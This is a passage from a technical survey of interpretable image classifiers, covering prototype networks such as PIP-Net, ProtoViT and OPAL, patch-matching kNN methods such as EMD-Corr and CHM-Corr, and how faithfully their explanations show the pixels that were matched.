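The columns of P(c) are the prototypes of class c, scaled to length 1. P(c)ᵀP(c) contains their dot products, and I is the identity matrix. Two perpendicular prototypes add nothing to the loss, while two identical ones add 2. TesNet also pushes the prototypes of different classes into separate regions of the feature space.

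Wang and colleagues designed ST-ProtoPNet in response to the separation cost, which pushes prototypes away from the boundary between classes. They call these prototypes trivial. Their network keeps a set of them and adds a set of support prototypes close to the boundary. The term "support" comes from the support vector machine, an older classifier that relies on the training examples nearest to the boundary. Both sets share a backbone, and the network adds their class scores.

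For each pair of classes, a closeness term finds the two least similar support prototypes, one from each class, and pulls them together. A discrimination term finds the most similar pair of trivial prototypes and pushes them apart. The support prototypes tend to show the bird, while the trivial ones show both bird and background. ST-ProtoPNet projects both sets onto training patches, so the patches it displays are still the ones it uses for comparison. Its drawback is the number of prototypes, which *ProtoS-ViT* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2024) lists as 8,000 on CUB.

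### PIP-Net: training patches as illustrations

PIP-Net is motivated by a weakness that projection cannot repair, which is that one prototype can match objects that look different to people. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with clip-art scenes of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A network could satisfy ProtoPNet's cluster cost by giving suns and dogs almost the same feature vector and storing a single prototype for both. Projection might then turn this prototype into a patch of a sun. The network would really be comparing images with that patch, but the user would not know that a dog matches it equally well.

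PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors at all. Each feature map in the backbone's output is a prototype, which gives up to 768 with the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone and 2,048 with ResNet-50. At every grid position, the network applies a softmax across the feature maps, so the value z(h,w,d) is the probability that the patch at position (h,w) belongs to prototype d. The largest value on each map becomes the prototype's presence score p(d), between 0 and 1, and the score of class k is

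S(k) = Σ over d of w(d,k) · p(d), with every w(d,k) ≥ 0

In PIP-Net, no weight between a prototype and a class can be negative, so a prototype can add to a class's score but never lower it. If a photograph contains none of the relevant prototypes, all scores stay near zero and the network can leave the image unclassified. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the test images of cats and dogs, a PIP-Net trained on pets also accepted 12.9% of the bird photographs and 0.9% of the car photographs.

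Before PIP-Net learns any classes, it spends ten epochs learning which patches look alike. The program makes two altered versions of each photograph, which a person would still consider similar. If z′ and z″ are the softmax vectors of the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is

L_A = −(1/HW) Σ over (h,w) of log(z′(h,w) · z″(h,w))

where H and W are the height and width of the grid. Suppose only two prototypes matter. If both versions give (0.9, 0.1), the patch costs 0.20. If the second version gives (0.1, 0.9), it costs 1.71. Agreement alone is not enough, because two vectors of (0.5, 0.5) still cost 0.69. The cost reaches zero only if both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

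The network could achieve this by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. To prevent that, a second loss adds up each prototype's presence scores over a batch of photographs and applies the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the result, averaged over all prototypes. A sum of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.04 for a sum of 2. Each prototype therefore has to appear somewhere in the batch to keep the loss low, but appearing often reduces it little further. This suits features such as sky, which are naturally more common than others.

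The whole network then trains on the class labels for another 60 epochs. During this stage, log(S² + 1) replaces each class score S, which compresses high scores and so reduces the benefit of large weights. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero. The ConvNeXt version keeps 495 prototypes for CUB, and an average prediction involves ten of them, four of which count towards the predicted class.

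PIP-Net has no projection step because it has no stored vector to replace. The user sees the training patches with the highest values on a feature map, but the network never measures the distance between them and the new patch. It only computes the new patch's value on that map, which is also high. The training patches are therefore examples of what the prototype responds to and do not define it. Ten examples can still be more informative than one projected patch, because if suns and dogs shared a feature map, both might well appear among the ten.

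The examples are more useful when they resemble each other. On CUB, Nauta and colleagues checked how often the ten best patches for a prototype contained the same annotated body part. With a ResNet backbone, the average was 63% for PIP-Net and 44% for ProtoPNet. With ConvNeXt, PIP-Net reached 92%. But on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, Turbé and colleagues found that PIP-Net's explanations failed completely to pick out the parts that distinguish one species from another. They think the network stores such information at grid positions unrelated to where the parts are. If so, the example patches could look alike without showing what determined the label.

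### ProtoViT: several tokens per prototype

Most of the networks described so far use convolutional backbones. A vision transformer instead cuts the photograph into squares, here a 14 × 14 grid, and turns each square into a vector called a token. Its attention layers then let every token use information from all the others. An additional class token gathers information from the whole photograph.

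Ma and colleagues adapted prototypes to this backbone in ProtoViT. Each prototype consists of up to four vectors, called sub-prototypes, because four squares of a 14 × 14 grid cover the same share of the photograph as one position of a 7 × 7 grid. For each prototype, the network matches the sub-prototypes to tokens as follows:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every sub-prototype and every token.
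2. It pairs the two that are most similar and removes both from the search.
3. It limits the next choice to tokens at most one position away from the last match, including diagonally.
4. It repeats the search until every sub-prototype has a token of its own.

The prototype's score is the sum of the four similarities. The matched squares can form different shapes in different photographs, but they must stay next to each other. Without this restriction, one prototype matched both the beak and the feet of a least tern, which look alike at the scale of one square. Another prototype combined the red feet of a pigeon guillemot with their reflection in the water.

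Some features need fewer than four squares, so each sub-prototype has a switch that training can turn off. A coherence loss penalises the least similar pair of sub-prototypes within each prototype, which encourages the network to drop a sub-prototype that is unlike the others. The network then rescales the sum of the remaining similarities to make up for the dropped sub-prototypes. For example, if three remain with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the network multiplies their sum of 2.4 by 4/3 to get 3.2.

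Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes, then only the switches. The prototypes are then projected, and the last layer is refitted as in ProtoPNet. Another transformer network, ProtoPFormer, leaves out projection because it reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues suspect that ProtoPFormer's prototypes were too far from any real patch. If so, the distance that made projection reduce accuracy would also make even the nearest training patch a misleading picture of the prototype.

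Before making any comparison, ProtoViT subtracts the class token, a summary of the whole photograph, from every other token to emphasise what is special about each square. The stored vector therefore depends explicitly on the whole training photograph, not only on the four squares displayed. It is an exact copy of something the backbone computed, but the same four squares in a different photograph would give a different vector.

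### The case against projection

Turbé and colleagues left out projection because a vector tied to a single training patch fits neither of the two neuroscience theories they cite about how people represent a concept. One theory holds that people represent it as a collection of remembered examples, and the other that they represent it as an abstraction from those examples.

This is a reasonable argument about what a concept is, but it does not resolve Ma and colleagues' objection, because a network might form abstractions as people do and still give its users no reliable way to see them. ProtoConcept, which Ma and colleagues mention as an alternative to projection, shows several examples without losing the link to training images. Each of its prototypes is a ball in feature space, and the user sees training patches that lie inside it.

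ProtoS-ViT, by Turbé and colleagues, uses a large pretrained transformer, usually DINOv2, as a frozen backbone, whose weights don't change during training. Three added layers transform each token separately, and the network compares the results with 300 learned vectors, the prototypes, by cosine similarity. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the prototypes compete for each position. ProtoS-ViT then filters each prototype's activation map before taking the maximum, so the score also depends on how strongly the neighbouring positions match. A penalty on the number of prototypes in use reduces the 300 to about 39 for CUB, and an average prediction uses six. These explanations are among the shortest of any prototype network, but the prototypes need not lie close to any training patch.

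### Learned codes and fixed prototypes

Two designs from 2026 simplify training. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the backbone, and it learns the prototypes before using any class labels. The network stores a codebook, a list of typical feature vectors. Training assigns each latent patch to the code with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code towards the patch by reducing the squared distance between them. For a fixed assignment, the best position for a code is the mean of its patches. A new head, much like PIP-Net's, then learns the classes using a softmax over the codes, a maximum over positions and non-negative weights.

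The role of the softmax setting α is unclear. The published formula multiplies the cosine similarities by α, which is set to 0.1. A code with similarity 0.9 would then get only 1.04 times the probability of a code with similarity 0.5, so the codes would barely compete. If the network divides by α instead, the ratio is 55. Division fits what Janusz and colleagues say, that smaller values of α sharpen the competition.

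ProtoQuant does not require retraining the backbone, and the backbone's features cannot drift away from the codes. Janusz and colleagues call the prototypes grounded in the training data. This grounding is weaker than ProtoPNet's, because a code lies among the features of many training patches but need not equal any of them. Their comparison table also lists ProtoS-ViT as grounded, although it has no projection either, so the term does not guarantee that the displayed patch's features equal the stored vector.

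Shortening the explanations weakens their link to training images further. With 3,000 codes on CUB, keeping only the ten most heavily weighted codes per class reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Further training recovered nearly all of the loss but also adjusted the codes, so they may no longer lie at the centre of their patches.

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, use fixed prototypes instead of learning them. They object that earlier networks must fit prototypes to features that are still changing during training. OPAL reserves five output channels for each class, or 1,000 in total for CUB, and each prototype is a vector with a 1 in its own channel and 0 everywhere else. The network applies a softmax across the channels at each position, takes each channel's maximum over all positions and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then compares this vector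 with an anchor for each class, which has equal positive values in the class's five channels and zeros elsewhere, and chooses the class with the closest anchor.

All anchors have length 1, so the closest anchor is the one with the largest dot product. OPAL predicts the class whose five maxima have the largest sum. It is in effect a PIP-Net with five prototypes per class and equal weights.

OPAL trains in a single stage with cross-entropy alone, so it has no cluster or separation losses to balance. Competition between the channels also reduces duplication. Carretero and colleagues measured how often the five prototypes of the correct class peak at the same grid position, on a scale from 0% (all at different positions) to 100% (all at the same one). On CUB, the average was 1.7% with the softmax and 77.3% without it.

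A fixed prototype has no visual content until training determines which image features the backbone maps to its channel. The patches shown beside the prototype come from other photographs of the predicted class and, as in PIP-Net, show what the channel responds to. OPAL therefore solves a training problem by giving up the stored training patch that projection provided.

The table compares the designs on CUB. Published counts of explanation size differ in what they include. Nauta and colleagues count all 2,000 of ProtoPNet's prototypes for every prediction, because the network compares each one with the photograph. However, only the ten prototypes for the predicted class contribute much to that class's score.

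| Design | Prototype | Projection | Explanation size on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | One vector, one class | Yes | 2,000 in all, 10 per class |
| ProtoPShare | One vector, merged across classes | Yes | 400 in all |
| ProtoPool | One vector, assigned to several classes | Yes | 202 in all |
| ProtoTree | One vector at each branching point | Yes, once after training | 202 in all, about 8 on a path |
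| Deformable ProtoPNet | Movable group of vectors | Yes | 4 or 9 parts per prototype |
| TesNet | One vector, perpendicular to others of its class | Yes | 2,000 in all, 10 per class |
| ST-ProtoPNet | One vector, near or far from the class boundary | Yes | 8,000 in all, 40 per class |
| PIP-Net | A feature map | No | 495 in all, about 4 for the predicted class |
| ProtoViT | Up to four adjacent vectors | Yes | 2,000 in all, 10 per class |
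| ProtoS-ViT | One vector, shared between classes | No | 39 in all, about 6 for the predicted class |
| ProtoQuant | A code close to many training features | No | 1,498 in all after pruning, at most 10 per class |
| OPAL | A fixed output channel | No | 1,000 in all, 5 per class |

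## Matching the new image directly to training images

Prototype networks condense the training photographs into a few hundred or a few thousand vectors or channels. A classifier can instead keep the photographs and search them for every new image. A kNN classifier does this, but it compares pooled feature vectors, so it can show which training photographs led it to predict "house wren" but not which parts of them resemble the new bird. Two classifiers from 2022, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, add patch correspondences to kNN and learn no prototypes.

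### Rebuilding an image from training patches

An earlier method, CompNN (compositional nearest neighbours), interprets networks that produce an image instead of a single label. In *Patch Correspondences for Interpreting Pixel-level CNNs*, Fragoso, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied it to networks that mark every pixel of a street scene as road, building and so on, or that turn such a map back into a photograph. For each patch of the new image, CompNN finds the training patch with the smallest cosine distance in the features of a chosen layer. Copying these patches into place rebuilds the input. Because every training input is aligned pixel by pixel with an output, CompNN can also copy the corresponding output patches to approximate the network's output.

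Matching whole images allows only N possible explanations from N training images. If each image has K patches, and any training patch can go in any position, there are (NK)^K combinations, so two images with three patches each give 216. On photographs of building facades, the network labelled 51.1% of pixels correctly. Copying the labels of the single most similar training image scored 17 to 20 points lower than the network, whereas combining patches from 16 similar images scored 3.2 points higher. The similar accuracy of the network and the combined patches suggests that the patches capture much of what the network learned, though it does not prove that the two outputs agree pixel by pixel.

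In one example, a network drew a red awning although nothing in its input seemed to indicate one. CompNN rebuilt the facade with doors from one training image and a red awning from another, so the second image is a plausible source of the awning. Fragoso and colleagues also restricted the search to facades of a certain colour, and the rebuilt facade took on that colour. The restriction would not have changed the network's own picture, because CompNN only reads the network's features. CompNN is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and the correspondences become part of a prediction only if a classifier uses them to choose the label.

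### Shortlist, re-ranking and vote

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr on a ResNet-50 backbone that they left unchanged. Both classifiers label an image in three steps:

1. They compare its pooled feature vector with that of every training image and keep the 50 with the smallest cosine distance.
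2. They match patches between the new image and each of the 50, and sort the 50 by how well the patches match.
3. They let the first 20 vote, and the most common label wins.

In one example, a photograph shows a small ibex (a wild goat) against a cloudy blue sky. Ordinary kNN labels it "parachute" because most parachute photographs have the same kind of sky. CHM-Corr mainly matches the animal and labels the photograph correctly.

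The shortlist saves time, since patch matching takes much longer than comparing two vectors. It also seems to improve the result. EMD-Corr derives from a face identification method that Phan and Nguyen (2021) describe in *DeepFace-EMD*. When they ranked all the stored faces by patch matching instead of only a shortlist of 100, the search took about 12 times as long and was less accurate with every weighting scheme they tried. Their method sorted the shortlist by a mixture of patch distance and whole-image distance, whereas EMD-Corr sorts it by patch distance alone.

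That order affects the label less than the word "re-ranking" suggests, because the first 20 images all get an equal vote. Apart from ties, patch matching can change the label only by moving images into or out of the first 20, and reordering images within the 20 affects only which ones the user sees. If 45 of the 50 shortlisted photographs show the same species, that species gets at least 15 of the 20 votes, however the patches match.

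### Earth mover's distance

EMD-Corr measures how well two images match by the earth mover's distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one pile of earth into another. *DeepEMD* (2020), which applied it to classification from very few examples, describes the same problem as shipping goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost. Here the suppliers are the 49 latent patches q(i) of the new image, and the customers are the 49 latent patches g(j) of a training image. Every patch has a weight, written u(i) for the new image and v(j) for the training image, and the weights of each image add up to 1. The cost of moving one unit of weight from q(i) to g(j) is their cosine distance d(i,j). The unknowns are the flows f(i,j), the amounts to move:

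minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i,j) · f(i,j)

subject to f(i,j) ≥ 0, Σⱼ f(i,j) = u(i) for every i, and Σᵢ f(i,j) = v(j) for every j

The last two conditions come from *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2021), whose version of the problem EMD-Corr adopts. They force every patch to send or receive exactly its own weight. Without them, the optimal solution would put all the flow on the closest pair of patches, and two photographs that shared one patch of blue sky would count as nearly identical.

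The weights come from a cross-correlation map, which compares each patch of one image with the pooled feature vector of the other. If q̄ and ḡ are the two pooled vectors, then before rescaling to a sum of 1 the weights are

u(i) = max(0, cos(q(i), ḡ)) and v(j) = max(0, cos(g(j), q̄))

A patch gets a high weight if it resembles the other picture as a whole. Zhao and colleagues wanted this weighting to play down background and to handle pairs in which one photograph shows the entire object and the other only a part. When Nguyen and colleagues gave all patches the same weight instead, EMD-Corr's accuracy fell from 84.98% to 79.72% on the bird dataset CUB, but by only 0.46 points on ImageNet. For faces, Phan and Nguyen found that equal weights did as well as weights from the pooled vector, presumably because the face photographs are cropped so closely that nearly every patch shows part of the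 face.

A toy case with two patches per image and invented numbers shows how the distance works. The new photograph shows an ibex's head with weight 0.7 and sky with weight 0.3. Candidate A is another ibex, with head 0.7 and grass 0.3. Candidate B is a parachute, with canopy 0.3 and sky 0.7. The distances between the patches are as follows:

| Patch of the new image | A: head | A: grass | B: canopy | B: sky |
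|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sky | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

For A, the cheapest plan moves all of the head's weight to the other head and all of the sky's weight to the grass:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

For B, the sky matches almost perfectly, but it has only 0.3 to send. The head has to fill the remaining 0.4 of B's sky and the whole canopy:

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.615

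A therefore ranks first, even though the closest pair of patches in the table belongs to B.

This example keeps the new image's weights the same for both candidates. In EMD-Corr they depend on the candidate, which can weaken the result. B is mostly sky, so its pooled vector resembles sky, and the map would give the sky in the ibex photograph a higher weight when comparing it with B. If the weights became 0.3 for the head and 0.7 for the sky, the cost for B would fall to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275, hardly more than A's 0.25. Because the map emphasises whatever the two pictures have in common, it suppresses background that only one of them has but can give more weight to background they share.

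### Sinkhorn's method and the cut to five pairs

With 49 patches on each side there are 2,401 flows to determine for each of the 50 candidates. EMD-Corr uses Sinkhorn's method, which solves a slightly different problem much faster. It adds the term λ Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i,j) log f(i,j) to the cost, which favours spreading the flow over many pairs. The best flows then have the form

f(i,j) = a(i) · exp(−d(i,j)/λ) · b(j)

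and only the factors a(i) and b(j) are unknown. The program starts with the grid of values exp(−d(i,j)/λ), rescales each row to add up to u(i), then rescales each column to add up to v(j). Rescaling the columns disturbs the rows, so it repeats the two steps, 100 times in EMD-Corr, until both sets of sums are nearly right.

The setting λ controls how much flow goes to poor matches. In the toy case, a λ of 0.1 sends about 0.002 of the head's weight to the grass and gives candidate A a cost of 0.252, close to the exact 0.25. A λ of 0.5 sends 0.11 to the grass and raises the cost to 0.37.

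Earlier methods added up all 2,401 products of distance and flow. No user could look through that many pairs, so EMD-Corr keeps only the five with the largest flow and adds up their products:

D(Q,G) = Σ over the five pairs of d(i,j) · f(i,j)

In preliminary trials, nine or more pairs made the pictures too crowded, and three gave users too little information. EMD-Corr computes each candidate's score from only the five pairs it shows, which is important for faithfulness. If it had used all the pairs for ranking and shown only five, users would have seen a small sample of the evidence, as with the three prototypes that Chen and colleagues listed for each woodpecker. Finding the five pairs still takes the whole flow calculation.

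Summing only five pairs hardly affects accuracy. On CUB, EMD-Corr scored 84.98% with five pairs and 85.42% with all 2,401, a difference of about 25 photographs out of 5,794. On ImageNet, it scored slightly higher with five pairs (74.93%) than with all of them (74.59%).

However, the sum is no longer an earth mover's distance, and the published formula does not divide it by the total flow in the five pairs. As a result, a candidate can rank higher even though its patches match less well. Suppose one candidate's five pairs each carry a flow of 0.05 at a distance of 0.3, while another's each carry 0.03 at a distance of 0.4. The first scores 0.075 and the second 0.060, so the second ranks higher, because more of its flow lies in pairs that the formula ignores.

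Equal weights make the choice of pairs almost arbitrary, because there is then an exact solution in which each patch sends its whole weight, 1/49, to a single partner. All 49 pairs tie in that solution, so the five chosen ones carry about a tenth of the total flow. Only the smoothing in Sinkhorn's method would separate the pairs. This may partly explain why EMD-Corr scores five points lower on birds with equal weights, along with the extra influence they give the background.

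### CHM-Corr: correspondences first

EMD-Corr measures similarity between all patches and derives the correspondences from it. CHM-Corr finds the correspondences before measuring similarity, using a separate network called the Convolutional Hough Matching network (CHM), which other researchers trained to find corresponding points in two photographs of the same kind of object. CHM-Corr marks the centre of each of the 49 patches in the new image, and CHM predicts where each point lies in the training image.

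CHM first compares features at all pairs of positions, at several scales. Each possible match then counts as a vote for a certain shift and change of size between the two images, and matches that agree gain strength. If a bird's beak and eye both correspond to points slightly higher and further left in the other image, a match that moves the wing the same way gains more strength than one that moves it to the opposite corner. The earth mover's distance ignores a patch's position, except to the extent that the backbone's features reflect it.

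CHM-Corr then scores the candidate as follows:

1. It computes the cross-correlation map of the new image and discards every patch with a value below 0.55, a threshold that Nguyen and colleagues chose on training images set aside for the purpose.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each remaining patch and its partner, using the features of the ResNet-50 backbone.
3. It adds up the five highest similarities.

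The correspondences and the similarities therefore come from different networks. CHM, which has its own ResNet-101 backbone, finds the matching locations in the two images, and ResNet-50 measures how similar those locations are. Nguyen and colleagues also tried two other matching networks and chose CHM because it was the fastest and most accurate.

Because only the five best matches count, a mismatch can leave the score unchanged. If seven patches pass the threshold, a bird of the wrong species might match five patches of the body at 0.92 and two patches of the head at 0.40, while a bird of the right species matches all seven at 0.90. The wrong species then scores 4.60 and the right one 4.50. A birdwatcher would rule out the wrong species because of its head, but neither the score nor the boxes drawn for the user include the head. This is a weakness in principle, since closely related birds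 often differ in a single marking.

### Five patches or five body parts

The best-matching patches may not show anything an expert would look at. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CUB, which has annotated points for 15 bird parts. Their variant of CHM-Corr, CHM-Corr+, ignores the cross-correlation map and uses the patches containing five of these points, such as the beak, the tail and the right wing. CHM finds each patch's partner in the training image, and the variant adds up the similarities as before.

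The automatically chosen patches gave an accuracy of 83.27%, and the five body parts gave 81.54%. Using more body parts helped only a little, with ten giving 82.34% and all 15 giving 82.27%. With a backbone trained on ImageNet instead of on photographs of animals and plants, CHM-Corr again scored higher than the variant, at 53.65% compared with 49.63%.

The result supports the claim that the automatic patches are more useful to this classifier. Nguyen and colleagues go further and call it strong evidence that these patches are more important than the parts defined by experts. But the comparison changes both how patches are chosen and where they can lie. CHM-Corr keeps the five best-matching patches for each candidate, while the variant has to use the same parts every time, even those that match badly, and has fewer than five when a bird hides a foot or a wing. CHM-Corr's patches can also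 lie outside the bird. If a species usually perches on reeds, a patch of reeds helps the vote, but an expert's list of body parts excludes it. Without a version that chooses patches automatically but only from the bird's body, nobody can tell how much of the 1.73 points comes from better bird parts and how much from background.

For the user, the result means that a correct label can come with boxes around a branch, which faithfully report what CHM-Corr compared.

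### What the user does not see

The explanation shows up to five training images of the predicted class, with the five matched patches marked in each. These are the highest-ranked images among the votes for that class, and the marked patches determined their rank. The user also sees the class's share of the 20 votes next to the label.

Suppose a label wins with nine of 20 votes. The user sees a confidence of 45% and five of the images that voted for the label. The user doesn't see the other four, or the 11 images that voted for other labels, although some of those 11 may rank above every image shown. In a close decision between two tern species, the images that voted for other labels are the best evidence that the winning label may be wrong. ProtoPNet's table at least lists the runner-up and its points.

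The explanation also leaves out how the shortlist was chosen. CUB has 5,994 training photographs, and comparing pooled vectors eliminates all but 50 of them before any patch matching begins. On ImageNet, this first step eliminates more than 99.99%. If none of the 50 photographs shows the right species, patch matching cannot recover it, and the boxes do not reveal the problem. The whole-image comparison that selects the 50 is as opaque as in an ordinary kNN classifier.

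Within these limits, the training images influence the prediction more directly than in any prototype network. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one can change or replace the training set without retraining. Deleting a mislabelled photograph removes its vote immediately, and adding photographs of a new species lets the classifier predict that species. On CUB this control is nearly complete, because the backbone was trained on a different collection, iNaturalist, and its weights stayed fixed. Apart from a few settings, the CUB photographs therefore affect the prediction only through the search. On ImageNet the backbone learned from the same images that the classifier searches, so deleting an image would not remove its effect on the weights.

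### ProtoKNN: prototypes and neighbours together

ProtoKNN combines the two approaches and, unlike EMD-Corr, learns prototypes. A classifier based on similarity between images is more practical when images of unknown classes may appear, but ProtoPNet's training does not suit one because it depends on a weighted last layer. In *This Looks Like It Rather Than That*, Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues changed the training so that prototypes work with a kNN classifier.

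*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 prototype models, of which only ProtoKNN has a kNN classifier. ProtoKNN's prototypes represent patches, belong to one class each and use cosine similarity, so it differs from ProtoPNet mainly in the final step. It looks for training images that match the prototypes in a similar way to the new image, instead of adding up similarities for each class. For example, if a bird matches a red-crown prototype strongly and a striped-wing prototype weakly, its neighbours are other birds that do the same.

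The explanation then has two parts, the neighbours that determine the label and the prototypes that determine which training images are neighbours. This also brings back the question of what each prototype stands for, which EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr avoid by comparing real patches with each other.

### PCNN: a trained comparator

EMD-Corr uses the backbone's features unchanged. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead train a network to compare images. They assume that an organisation already has a good classifier, C, that it cannot retrain, and they add a second network, S, called the comparator. S takes two photographs and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show the same class. PCNN stands for probable-class nearest neighbours, the training images that S compares with the new one.

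The combined model, written C × S, works as follows:

1. C assigns a probability to every class, and the model keeps the ten most likely classes.
2. For each of the ten, the model finds the training image closest to the new one, by Euclidean distance between C's pooled feature vectors.
3. S compares the new image with each of these ten neighbours.
4. The model multiplies each class's probability by the score from S, and the class with the largest product wins.

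Suppose C gives Caspian tern a probability of 0.5 and elegant tern 0.4. If S scores the nearest training image of a Caspian tern 0.3 and that of an elegant tern 0.8, the products are 0.15 and 0.32, and the label changes to elegant tern. On CUB, the right species is among C's top ten predictions for 98.63% of test images, so even a perfect comparator could raise accuracy only to that level.

The comparator S begins with a copy of C's backbone, which turns each photograph into 49 latent patches. Attention layers then combine information across patches, both within each image and between the two images. A small four-layer network takes a summary vector from each image and returns a single score for the whole pair, not for individual patches.

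S is trained on pairs of training images. Each image forms up to ten positive pairs with its nearest neighbours from the same class. It forms negative pairs with the nearest image from each of the wrong classes that C scores as most likely. These negative pairs are hard to tell apart because those classes are the species that look most alike. When Nguyen and colleagues drew the negative pairs from random classes instead, the accuracy of C × S on CUB fell from 88.59% to 86.55%. Training also changes the copied backbone, so the features in S come to differ from those in C, which stay fixed.

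To find out what the training contributes, they removed C's probabilities from the product and let different comparators choose among the ten classes alone:

| Method of choosing among the ten classes | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| C's own probabilities | 85.83% |
| C's probabilities × trained comparator | 88.59% |
| Trained comparator alone | 87.72% |
| Trained four-layer network, no attention layers | 83.76% |
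| Cosine similarity of pooled vectors, no training | 60.20% |
| Earth mover's distance between patches, no training | 54.83% |

The last two rows use features from a good bird classifier, so "no training" means only that the comparison step wasn't trained. The trained comparator scores almost 33 points higher than the earth mover's distance. Most of that gap comes from training on hard pairs, since even the simple network without attention layers accounts for 29 points of it.

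The table is weaker evidence about EMD-Corr than it seems. EMD-Corr reached 84.98% on CUB with the same type of backbone and the same distance, because it had 20 voters from a shortlist in which the right species was usually well represented. In the PCNN test, each class has only one photograph, and the distance is used to pick the right one from ten lookalikes. The figure for cosine similarity is also puzzling. Choosing the most similar of the ten photographs is close to kNN with one neighbour, and kNN with 20 neighbours scored 85.46% on such features. Using one neighbour instead of 20 should lower accuracy, but a drop of 25 points is large, and details of the test may account for some of it. The ablation does show that distances in a classifier's feature space are not a reliable way to identify a species when each species is represented by one photograph. It also suggests that EMD-Corr's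 accuracy comes more from the shortlist and the vote than from the patches it displays.

The trained comparator, S, cannot simply replace C either. With a ResNet-18 on Stanford Dogs, C alone scored 78.75%, S alone 75.34%, and their product 79.58%.

C × S is only partly interpretable. Its last step is completely open, since the user can see ten photographs, ten probabilities and ten comparator scores, multiply each probability by its score and get the same label. The photographs take part in the prediction, because replacing one would change its score, and they include the rival species that EMD-Corr's display leaves out. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation covers how the labels are reordered, not how C arrived at them. S is also opaque, because it is a deep network with attention layers and has no simple formula behind its scores.

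EMD-Corr breaks the similarity of two photographs into five distances between patches, which a user can inspect individually. The trained comparator in C × S, which brings most of the gain in accuracy, cannot be broken down this way. A user who wants to know why it gave one tern 0.3 and another 0.8 sees only whole images and their scores, and would need a post-hoc method to find out which parts of the birds made the difference.

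## Showing which pixels were matched

The comparator in C × S doesn't show users any patches. Prototype networks, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr do mark patches, but they compare feature vectors, so they need a separate step to determine which pixels to show for each vector.

### From a 7 × 7 map to a box

ProtoPNet's program enlarges the activation map from 7 × 7 to 224 × 224 by cubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the 49 scores to fill in the values between them. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels above the 95th percentile. The program does the same with the prototype's training photograph, so both pictures in "this looks like that" depend on the enlargement. ProtoTree's version sets every score except the highest to zero before enlarging the map.

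A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, about 2,500 of which lie above the 95th percentile. A compact peak therefore gives a box of roughly 50 × 50 pixels, whatever the matched feature's size. Because a percentile is relative, a prototype with no real counterpart in the photograph still gets a box. If the map has two peaks, the box covers both and everything between them. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) add that interpolation makes the map look finer than it is. A non-expert may think the network scored every pixel, when there are only 49 scores.

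Enlargement also assumes that the top-left score belongs to the top-left of the photograph, but the classification doesn't require this. ProtoPNet keeps only the maximum of each map, so a backbone that swapped the rows and columns of its output grid would produce the same class scores, with the boxes in the wrong places. Real backbones don't swap positions like this because convolution keeps them in order, but the pixels that matter most to a latent patch may not lie at its centre.

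### How much of the photograph one latent patch depends on

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect it. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters, each position depends on 3 × 3 pixels, and after two layers on 5 × 5. A pooling layer that halves the grid doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, so the filters after it widen the field twice as fast. The width of the field is

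R = 1 + Σ over layers l of (k(l) − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

where k(l) is the filter width in layer l and the stride is the step from one filter position to the next. ProtoPNet's added 1 × 1 layers contribute nothing, since k − 1 is zero.

For VGG-19, the formula gives a receptive field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph, so the central latent patch can depend on every pixel. Near the edges, part of the field falls outside the photograph, so the average field over all 49 positions covers 70.4% of the image. Carmichael and colleagues list 52.5% for VGG-16, and 100% for the ResNet and DenseNet backbones used for the best published results of ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool. The box covers about 5% of the image in each case. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr mark grid squares without enlarging a map, but their ResNet-50 features have equally wide fields.

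The receptive field shows only which pixels can affect a latent patch. Most of them may have very little effect, and measuring their influence requires an experiment.

### Deleting the marked pixels

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested whether the marked pixels produce the similarity score. They compared enlargement with two methods that work backwards through the network from the score to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient of the score over several noisy copies of the photograph. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied the average by the pixel values. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which Srishti Gautam and co-authors developed for ProtoPNet, divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches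 the pixels.

The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by one of the methods and mask the top a%.
2. Recompute the similarity s̃ between the prototype and the latent patch at the position that originally matched best.
3. Divide it by the original similarity s, which gives the ratio τ(a) = s̃/s.

If the method found the right pixels, τ drops quickly. Xu-Darme and colleagues raised *a* from 0% to 2% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. They stopped there because a heavily masked photograph is unlike anything in the training set, and the network might react to the masking itself. Two per cent is about 1,000 pixels, the area of one grid square.

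They reported the area under the curve of τ. Dividing it by the area for a score that never drops gives the average share of the similarity that remained. The table shows this share for test photographs, so lower is better:

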